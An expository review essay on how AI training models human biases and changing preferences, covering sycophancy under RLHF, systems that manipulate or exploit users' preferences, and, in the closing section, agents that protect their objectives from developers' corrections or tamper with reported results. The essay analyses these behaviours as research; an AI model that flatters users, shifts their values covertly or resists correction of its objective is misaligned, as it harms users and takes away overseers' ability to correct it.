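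This result is useful for engineering but is weak evidence about psychology. Most of the improvement came from updating the comparison copy, and the method also worked in mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on how anyone perceives probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter there because models reason in human language. They also had to assume that people misperceive the probability of text in the same way as the probability of winning money, since directly measuring how people perceive the probability of text is impractical.

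### Giving biased ratings less weight

Horter and colleagues do try to correct for bias. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

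In their method, a second language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a rating with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps a high β. If the method gave a low β to every rating of a tricky question, it would discard the most useful ones.

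Suppose three biased raters prefer one of two answers and one sound rater prefers the other. The reward model will favour the sound rater's answer only if the sound rating's β is more than three times that of each biased rating. If all four ratings have the same β, it will favour the biased raters' answer. Values of 0.98 for the sound rating and 0.02 for each biased one easily meet the condition. But if the judge is unsure and gives D = 0.4 for the sound rating and 0.6 for the others, the values of β are 0.73 and 0.27. The ratio is only 2.7, so the reward model still favours the biased raters' answer.

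If a smoker lights up nine times in ten, the system would have to give each abstention more than nine times the weight of each cigarette for the abstentions to outweigh the cigarettes. If the smoker lights up at every opportunity, no ratio would be enough, because there are no abstentions to weight. Like any change to β, the method can only reduce how much a cigarette counts as evidence.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, each with one sound answer and one typical biased answer. They simulated the raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. They trained a reward model on the labels and a small language model on the reward model's scores. The table shows how often the language model gave the sound answer.

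| Biased labels for each sound label | Same β for every rating | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. The method therefore improved the model even with three biased labels for every sound one. A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0%, and there was no significant loss on a general test of truthfulness. On a much smaller test of 21 questions, the method again did far better than a fixed β, at 49% against about 10%. With so few questions, its 8-point lead over the untrained model could have been chance.

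The gains depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases where the judge picked out the more biased answer over 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. So the method mostly passes on the judge's existing ability to detect bias. This is still useful because a developer can use one good judge to clean up millions of ratings.

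A judge that is consistently wrong would be worse than one that guesses, because it would discount the sound ratings. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases their judge for the larger set got backwards, then reversed its verdicts on those biases. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives a reason to expect such errors, since it lists misreading people's preferences from their behaviour among the sources of human-like biases in language models. A judge that takes choices at face value would not recognise the smoker's choice to smoke as biased. The paper also considers whether models copy human biases regardless of the drawbacks, or mainly when the drawbacks are small.

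The experiment's main weakness is its use of simulated labels and questions with known right answers. The researchers needed those answers to create the labels, correct the judge, choose k and θ, and score the results. The Linda puzzle has a known right answer, but if raters compare two pieces of advice about whether to leave a secure job, nobody can collect 20 examples of biased choices without first deciding which choices are mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This limit is reasonable, but it excludes many of the decisions for which people want advice.

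### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

Training can greatly enlarge a bias in the ratings. With a fixed β and three biased labels for every sound one, fewer than one answer in fifty was sound. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training amplifies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

In their idealised account of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number s measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time, and three in four raters prefer the answer that agrees. The reward model scores agreement 1.1 higher than correction, as before. The trained model then agrees 75% of the time at s = 1 and 90% of the time at s = 2. At s = 4 it agrees 99%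 of the time, although nobody asked for a model that almost always agrees and a quarter of the raters preferred the correction.

A model doesn't always become more sycophantic when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Light training has that effect only if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and one excellent correction can change the average. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, very good correction only 1% of the time. If all ten corrections are equally likely, their average reward is slightly higher than that of the agreeing answer, so light training makes the model a little less sycophantic even though raters preferred agreement in most comparisons.

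Shapira and colleagues also examined public reward models. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Generating more replies to these questions and keeping the one with the highest reward made the results more sycophantic, while doing the same on the other questions made them less so. RLHF therefore pushes towards agreement on a large minority of questions where the user is mistaken.

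Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the same person writes the question and rates the answers, as when users of a chatbot rate its replies. If so, developers could reduce it by having someone else rate the answers.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1.1 would bring the model back to agreeing half the time. This is an explicit bias model like the smoker's, except that the bias is towards agreement instead of the next cigarette. They prove that, in their idealised setting, the penalty is the smallest change that prevents training from increasing sycophancy.

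They didn't test the penalty, although they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also requires knowing that the user is wrong. A developer can check a claim about the capital of Australia, but not a statement like "I think I should move back home."

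### Modelling what raters think they saw

Evaluators can also misjudge an answer because they don't understand what the AI did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and some evaluators gave it good ratings when it had only moved in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believes happened. If this model indicates that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the system can credit the good rating to grasping.

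The main example for language models is computer code with a security vulnerability that the rater misses. The rater cares about whether code is valid, whether it is simple, and whether it has syntax errors or vulnerabilities. The rater's score is the sum of the values of the features that the rater *believes* are present. Suppose valid code is worth 4 and a vulnerability is worth −10. The rater sees four pieces of code and gives a 4 to one that is valid but has a vulnerability the rater missed. The other three pieces are enough to work out the values of validity, simplicity and syntax errors.

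A system that assumes the rater noticed everything would infer that vulnerabilities are worth 0, since valid code with a vulnerability got the score expected for valid code alone. A system that accounts for the rater missing the vulnerability could not infer the value of vulnerabilities from the scores. The value could be −10 or positive. Lang and Forré therefore add a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the rater notices, which scores 4 − 10 = −6.

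| What the system assumes | Pieces of code | Inferred value of a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| The rater noticed everything | Four | 0 |
| The rater noticed everything | Five | −5, a compromise between two conflicting scores |
| The rater missed the hidden vulnerability | Four | Unknown |
| The rater missed the hidden vulnerability | Five | −10, the true value |

The example shows that a system can learn the right values from a rater who makes mistakes if it has an accurate account of the mistakes and a case that the rater understood. It also avoids the most difficult normative question, which is what counts as a mistake. Almost any rater who learned about the hidden vulnerability would agree that the score of 4 was a mistake, but it is much less clear that a rater who likes agreement or a smoker who likes cigarettes is making one.

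It is difficult to know what the rater believed. The theory assumes that we know every feature that matters to the rater and how strongly the rater believes each one is present in every example. Lang and Forré accept that this is unrealistic, and prove that a more flexible model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the exact one can, and if the feedback is still enough to determine the answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they present this as a preliminary proposal. Models of what raters believe become more necessary as AI models write more code than people can read carefully.

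### Changing how raters answer

If a model of raters is wrong, a developer can also try to make the raters fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using tasks with several steps, where people may judge either the results or the decisions. For instance, winning the lottery is a good result, but buying a ticket is usually a poor decision. A system that treats a judgement about decisions as a judgement about results will learn the wrong reward.

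Their participants compared short routes in a delivery game after learning how many points each event was worth. The researchers tried three ways to make people judge by results or by decisions:

- They displayed the relevant score beside each route. People's choices moved clearly towards the intended standard, but a developer who could calculate these scores would already know the reward.
- They taught people to calculate the score themselves, with 10 people in each group. This also worked in the same game. When people moved on to a new game, only those who had learned to judge by results showed a clear shift. Judging by decisions takes more calculation, and the researchers suspect that people got tired.
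- They changed only the question, with nine people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly compared with "Which path do you prefer?". "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Better agreement with the model usually led to better learned rewards. In one exception, people who had learned to judge by results in the first game did so more consistently, yet the system learned worse rewards from their choices. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly shifted people towards a different one. Developers would therefore have to test each wording rather than rely on its apparent meaning.

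The study didn't involve language models, and its standards mostly coincide when raters compare single replies. They come apart when an AI agent works through a long task. An agent that skips its tests and happens to produce working code does well on results and badly on decisions. Asking raters clearly which of these to judge is cheap, and probably worth doing whatever bias model a developer uses. It doesn't remove the need for a normative assumption, since the developer still has to choose the standard. (Systems that learn to influence their users raise a more serious problem.)

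### Written guidance

Developers can also explain in ordinary language how a model should treat people. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, each describing how the company wants its models to behave. Like a bias model, such guidance can address what to do when a person's request conflicts with their longer-term interests.

Suppose that on Sunday the smoker asks an assistant for help quitting, and on Monday morning asks for the nearest shop that sells cigarettes. A developer might write, "Take people's long-term goals seriously, but respect their right to decide." This instruction also covers the unused gym membership and the party invitation, without a separate term for each kind of temptation. Users can read and dispute the normative assumption it states, but few could find that assumption in a reward model's settings.

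However, the sentence doesn't specify how much Sunday's request should count on Monday. One language model could follow it by giving directions to the shop, and another by first reminding the person about quitting. The mathematical model of the smoker is more definite. It predicts that the person will smoke nine times in ten, so if they smoke half as often as that, researchers know that something in the model is wrong. Researchers can also test whether an assistant behaves well under written guidance, but the guidance makes no prediction about the smoker that they could check.

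A model also has to learn written guidance through training. If human raters decide which answers follow the guidance, their preference for answers that agree with them can affect the result. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or other AI models. That would avoid the raters' biases, but an AI model trained on human text may have similar ones.

A developer could combine the two approaches. Written guidance would define what a judge should treat as a mistake, and a formula like Horter and colleagues' would turn the judge's verdicts into weights. The developer could then ask people about their choices some weeks later and compare their answers with the weights. If people stood by many of the choices the judge had discounted, the guidance or the judge would need to change.

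## Preferences that change, and AI systems that change them

Asking people weeks later whether they stand by a choice is a good check on a bias model only if their preferences haven't changed much since. Preferences often do change, and an AI system that people talk to every day may be one of the reasons. Even a perfectly accurate bias model wouldn't solve this problem, because a system designed to satisfy people can succeed by changing what they want.

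### Evidence that preferences move

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that preferences change over minutes, years and generations. People's core values depend partly on how secure their early lives were. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults give more weight to meaningful relationships. Making a choice can also change a preference. People often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak.

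They also count an impatient person's reversals as changes in preference, but hyperbolic discounting can explain these reversals without any change in what the person likes. A brief reversal is therefore weak evidence of a changed preference, while a shift that lasts for weeks, after the mood or temptation has passed, is much better evidence.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, which divides the average shift by the spread of the scores) ranged from 0.74 to 1.58, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Two weeks later they had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07.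 The control conversations didn't change participants' judgements. Participants didn't notice that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The exact effect sizes are uncertain because the study had so few participants, and the growth over two weeks needs to be replicated. The effects also didn't extend to views about punishment, so the change was narrower than the title suggests.

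*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites three experiments on persuasion. In one, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model changed their views on policy. In another, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information. In the third, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These studies measured opinions and beliefs, and someone can give up a conspiracy theory without wanting anything different. But preferences depend partly on beliefs, so a system that can change beliefs can probably change many preferences too.

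### Making the person's reward function part of the model

Most alignment methods assume that a person has one reward function, which stays the same whatever the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, θ stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The system's actions can affect both the outside world and the next value of θ.

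If θ can take two values, there are in effect two versions of the person. Each has a view about every step, including those when the other version is present. For example, people have firm opinions now about a future in which someone has brainwashed them into being happy. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every version of the person that could arise.

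Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which keeps him a sceptic or turns him back into one.

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob the sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

(The values for doing nothing come from a second example in the paper's appendix, which the paper describes as mathematically identical.) The sceptic thinks the system should never show him conspiracy theories, and the believer thinks it always should. No policy is best for both, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

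Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's view at that step. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time do roughly this, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The first conspiracy video costs 100, because Bob is still a sceptic, and each later one earns 100. Over H steps the total is 100H − 200, while doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100. At any horizon above two steps, then, the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (One table in the appendix has the system start influencing him at two steps, which these values don't support.)

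If the sceptic strongly objected to conversion, he could give it a score far below −100, and lower the score further as the horizon grew, until conversion was no longer worthwhile. But the believer could then raise his own score in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

A system that uses real-time scores can even act against a wish that every version of the person shares. In another example from the appendix, the original person gives doing nothing a score of 5 and influence a score of 0, while the changed person gives them 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed person gives everything a higher score. Someone who thinks the changed person is simply happier might welcome this, but Carroll and colleagues would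 respect the wish that both versions share. The disagreement depends on whether scores from different versions of a person are on the same scale, and nobody has a good way to check.

Both this model and the earlier one fit the smoker. A bias model describes one lasting preference for abstaining plus a pull towards the next cigarette. A dynamic-reward model can describe a Sunday smoker who wants to quit and a Monday smoker who doesn't, and the record of cigarettes can't show which description is right. If the bias model is right, the system can discount Monday's craving as a mistake, but if the preference itself changed, somebody has to decide how much Monday's view should count. A system that uses real-time scores can also easily end the conflict by persuading the smoker that the health warnings are exaggerated. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an assistant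 for help avoiding fast food and it soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up truly satisfied, although she is eating badly.

### Holding on to the original preferences

One remedy is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. Developers do something close to this when they learn a reward model once and then train a system on it. If Bob starts as a sceptic, the remedy works and the system does nothing.

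If Bob is already a believer when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to show him conspiracy theories for ever. If he became a sceptic again, the system would ignore his new view and convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the reward model from time to time might not help, because Bob, as a believer, would ask for more conspiracy theories. In their less exotic example, a therapy chatbot learns a client's preferences at the outset. If the client approves of some unhealthy habits of thought at that point, the chatbot may encourage those habits, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

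Scoring by initial preferences can also push a person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man also named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that scores outcomes by his initial preferences should encourage him to become a poet and remain one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates it −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original ambition.

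### Eight ways to score the system

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which amounts to a different answer to the question of whose view should count.

| Objective | Whose view scores each step | What it does to Bob the sceptic | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts him if the horizon is above two steps | Unwanted influence |
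| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him, even with a one-step horizon | Unwanted influence, since earlier views count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Unwanted influence, through lock-in or as in Derek's case |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Unwanted influence, as in Derek's case, and no credit for helping people improve on their natural course |
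| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Excessive caution |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Unwanted influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | A version that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice | Unwanted influence if the developer chooses badly, and sometimes even if not |
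| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Excessive caution |

Bias models fall under privileged reward, the category in which Carroll and colleagues place both Evans and colleagues' approach and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, because each treats one set of preferences as correct and judges everything by it. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the developer chooses the set well, but their second example shows that the developer can't use the scores to decide which set to choose.

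In that example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates when tired and wants once energised. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Most people would find the nudge much easier to defend than Bob's conversion, though some would call it paternalistic. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no rule based only on the scores can get both cases right. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants. Here the preferences of each version of the person are fully known, and the system still needs a normative assumption.

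A natural objection is that the numbers leave out something important, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that a developer could include everything relevant in the rewards. The objection still suggests looking for the difference between Bob and Diana in how the system changes them.

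ParetoUD (for "Pareto-efficient" and "unambiguously desirable") is one of two objectives of their own that Carroll and colleagues propose. It allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing, then excludes any allowed policy if another is better for some version and worse for none. Showing a single conspiracy video fails the test because the sceptic would give that step −100 instead of 10. The test works better for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor now, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. However, the test doesn't determine which, although the choice affects who Taylor becomes. Someone torn between law and philosophy might want help deciding, but presumably not from a system that breaks ties arbitrarily.

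Another option is to combine the versions. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues mention, argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. If Bob's two versions count equally, showing him conspiracy theories averages 0 per step and doing nothing averages −45, so the system converts him. To prevent this, the sceptical version must get about 65% of the weight. Averaging still requires a choice of how much each version counts, and the result still depends on comparing scores between versions.

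### What a shorter horizon fixes

The real-time system doesn't influence Bob if it plans only two steps ahead, so a developer might hope to prevent manipulation by keeping the horizon short. A short horizon helps because a system that plans five steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and because it has less time to make up the reward it loses at first by influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for people who can change once and never change back. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, causing the change will score higher under a real-time objective once the horizon is long enough.

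But a system with a short horizon also fails to account for later harm. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon, however, could make it worthwhile to encourage addiction. In one constructed example, influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns more in total only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so either lengthening or shortening the horizon could introduce it.

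It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system chose one video at a time, but how long people kept watching depended on what it showed them next. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining and redeploying such a system will produce the policy that long-term planning would have found, as long as the system's predictions are accurate enough. The same would apply to a chatbot if its developer kept retraining it to give the answers that best predicted whether users came back.

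Training on users' ratings of single answers has a short horizon but doesn't avoid the problem, because a person rates an answer after reading it, when it has already had its effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to both the myopic and the final-reward objectives. They warn that RLHF may reward a model for flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, all of which can raise a rating without improving the answer. The sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues analysed is one example. A model that infers from a message what its user would like to hear can adjust its answer to match, even though it plans only one answer ahead.

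### What a bias model gives to a system with the wrong goal

A bias model describes a person's weaknesses, so a system could use it to exploit the person as well as to understand them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only your values has to offer you something worth having to get what it wants from you, whereas one that knows only your weaknesses can only exploit them. Armstrong's short post *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022) extends the claim to AIs "at all power and alignment levels".

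Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the argument with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos, and its goal is for the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that relate to what people enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The user has a matching set of five tastes and five weaknesses. The probability that the user watches to the end is

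P = exp(−a − b)

where a is the squared distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the squared distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user gets 10 − 100a from watching, compared with 0 from doing something else. Tricks therefore keep people watching but do them no good.

In an invented example, a system can recommend one of two videos. The first fits the user's tastes well (a = 0.07), but its tricks don't suit the user (b = 0.71). The user watches it to the end 46% of the time and gains 3. The second fits the user's tastes slightly less well (a = 0.124), but its tricks suit the user much better (b = 0.137). The user watches it to the end 77% of the time and loses 2.4. A system designed to keep people watching will recommend the second.

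These figures match the averages that Gorman and Armstrong found over 150 simulated users. Users finished 77% of the videos from a recommender that had information on both their tastes and their weaknesses, but ended up worse off, at about −2.4. They finished only 46% from one that always chose the video they would most enjoy, but ended up better off, at about +3. Among recommenders that were designed to increase watching and started with partial information, the one with information only on users' tastes did the least harm at first, and the one with information only on their weaknesses did the most.

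The difference was temporary, because each system learned the rest from what people watched. The one that knew tastes became more harmful as it discovered weaknesses, the other became less harmful, and both approached −2.4. So withholding a bias model from a system protects people only until the system infers it. Much of the simulation's conclusion also follows from its assumptions. It treats tastes and weaknesses as mathematically identical in their effect on watching, assumes that only tastes affect welfare, and gives the system a goal that conflicts with the user's from the start. The users' tastes never change, so it models exploitation but not the conversion of someone like Bob.

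The warning still matters for anyone who builds bias models. A more accurate model helps a system infer what people want, but it also makes a system with the wrong goal better at exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly instead of learning biases and then working back from behaviour. That is hard in the smoker's case, since a developer who can't tell temptation from preference has no direct record of values to offer. A more practical approach is to use a bias model to settle on an objective before deployment, and to test that objective thoroughly before giving the system any freedom to act on information about people's weaknesses.

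### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD is too cautious to be useful, since doing nothing always passes and would often be the only thing that does. They regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- *Inner coherence:* it shouldn't set a person's urges, goals, commitments and values against one another for long.
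- *Reflective endorsement:* the person shouldn't look back at the end and wish it had acted differently.
- *Bounded influence:* it may move preferences only so far, and so fast, from where they would have gone under some reference policy.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it may not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which preferences depend.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

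Bob's conversion is a useful test of these limits. He is a contented believer with little inner conflict and no regrets, so the limits on coherence and endorsement allow the conversion. The limit on factual errors rules it out, because the theories are false. None of the eight objectives sets a separate limit on false beliefs, so this is an improvement on them. But a change in moral judgement, like those in the chatbot experiment, needn't involve any factual error, and the main protection would then be the limit on influence.

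That limit adds up, over every step, how far the person's preferences are from where they would otherwise have been, so it penalises a lasting recovery far more heavily than a brief manipulation. Suppose an assistant helps the smoker lose the craving, which moves their preferences by 0.5, and the change lasts. The assistant has used 5 units of its allowance after ten weeks and 50 after a hundred. A manipulation of the same size just before an election uses only 0.5 if it wears off within a week. A different reference policy, such as that of a good human therapist, would help, because the difference would be zero if the therapist would have achieved the same result.

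Kanwal and Tran do not specify a reference policy, though they acknowledge that using no intervention as the reference is unsuitable for addiction. They also do not specify how to measure distances between preferences, how much conflict or regret to allow, or how to detect factual errors. Their proposal is therefore a framework for stating normative assumptions, and they have not yet tested it on people or an AI system.

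### Assistants that hold people to their past

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study a slower danger, in which an assistant learns a person's values faithfully and holds the person to them while society changes. In their simulations, 1,000 people each have an assistant. The assistant gradually updates its model of its user's values, the user drifts towards the values in that model, and the user also learns from friends and from the surrounding world. For one user in a world that changes at a steady speed v, they calculate how far the user ends up behind:

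lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its model, and w is how quickly the user learns from the world. With the paper's default values (v = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for someone whose assistant has no influence. With α = 0.5 it rises to 0.24. If α stays at 0.1 and the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048.

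People in this model have little reason to notice the problem. The gap between a user's values and the assistant's model of them is v/λ, or 0.02 with the default parameters, no matter how strongly the assistant influences the user. So the assistant seems to understand the user just as well even while it holds the user back. After a simulated sudden change in society, users with strongly influential assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using those assistants.

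The advice to keep an assistant's model of its user up to date is sensible, and it gives developers a reason not to treat a person's preferences as permanent. But the result that influence always makes things worse follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions, because the assistant in its model can only pull people towards their past. A real assistant might also bring its user new ideas. The paper's model also assumes that each moment has a best set of values and that people do better the closer they are to it, so someone who was slow to follow a society that was becoming crueller would score badly. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this, and say that they aren't making an ethical recommendation and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

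### Telling legitimate change from manipulation

Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight objectives but are cautiously optimistic. People help friends, pupils and patients to change, usually acceptably, without any agreed theory of which self matters most, and an AI system might do the same. This argument is a good answer to the demand for a perfect objective, and it fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of judging an assistant by the standards of its role. It is less reassuring about a system that maximises a score. A teacher with a vague idea of good teaching rarely looks for loopholes in it, but training can produce any form of influence that raises the score, and a widely used assistant would repeat that influence with millions of people.

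Developers therefore still need a way to recognise unacceptable influence. They can't judge this by the size or duration of a change, since chatbots have produced both lasting reductions in conspiracy beliefs and lasting shifts in moral judgement that people didn't know anyone had intended. They also can't rely on the person's satisfaction afterwards, because Bob the believer is satisfied.

Consent beforehand is a better sign. The smoker who asks for help quitting has approved the change in advance, and Bob hasn't. But Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people in ways they couldn't have foreseen. They can still agree to the method, as students do when they enrol on a course without knowing what they will come to think. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't explicitly represent preferences about being influenced, and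 suggest letting people score the move from one state of mind to another. Bob could then accept being persuaded by evidence but reject being worn down by repetition.

The method of influence also matters, and a bias model could protect people by identifying messages that exploit a weakness, such as those that work only on somebody who is tired, tempted or anchored to an irrelevant number. A developer could also test whether the influence lasts once people know about it. Researchers could repeat the chatbot experiment, tell half the participants afterwards what instructions the chatbot had, and see who returns to their original judgements. Those who keep the new judgement and can give reasons for it have probably heard a good argument. If most of the informed participants return to their original judgements, the chatbot's success depended on their not knowing what it was doing. The test is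 imperfect because people can find reasons for a view after the fact.

These signs distinguish between two assistants that would both leave the smoker content. One helps with the craving at the smoker's request, using methods it explains. The other quietly plays down the health risks until the smoker no longer wants to quit. A system that scored only the smoker's final satisfaction would have no reason to choose the first approach, and the second would probably be easier.

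## Whether an AI system would keep the model it was given

Once developers have chosen a model of human biases and set limits on how the system may influence people, they still need the system to keep to them. A capable system could depart from the model by changing its own objective, for example by editing its code. It could also revise its estimate of what a person wants as it learns, and stop listening to the person once it has learned enough. Or it could start to describe the world in new terms, in which the old model no longer makes sense. Developers would mostly like to prevent a system from rewriting its objective, but they need it to correct its mistakes about people, and they can hardly stop a learning system from improving its understanding of the world.

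### Changing the objective

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently capable system will protect its objective from change. A system deciding whether to adopt a new goal can judge the results only by its present goal, which would usually be achieved less well if the system began acting on the new one. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent and an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning books. The agent would be content with the fires after the change, but judged by its present goal they would be a disaster.

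Omohundro allowed for a few odd exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might gain by visibly adding a desire for revenge to its goals, because this would deter attackers.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument also depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its objective with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Suppose the program currently gets 1 point per win and expects to win five of its next ten games. After the change, it would stop trying and lose all ten.

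| How the agent evaluates the future | Keeping the objective | Replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever objective it will have then ("hedonistic") | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| By its present objective, assuming it will go on playing as before ("ignorant") | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| By its present objective, allowing for how it would play after the change ("realistic") | 5 | 0 | Keeps it |

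Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro expected. Everitt and colleagues prove that it will make only harmless changes to itself, even if it can make any change at any time. The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its objective but tampers with the evidence, for instance by making the chessboard program report wins that never happened.

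This stability is welcome if the objective is right, but it also preserves a wrong objective. Suppose an assistant's objective comes from the Boltzmann model of the smoker, in which each cigarette is worth 2.2 units more than abstaining. The developers notice that they left out temptation and try to replace the model. The assistant expects the person to smoke at nine breaks in ten under the present model, but at only one in ten if the new model leads it to help the person quit. Measured by its present objective, the correction would lose 17.6 units over ten breaks, so a realistic agent has a reason to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues' reward lock-in can happen without such resistance, because nobody updates the model.

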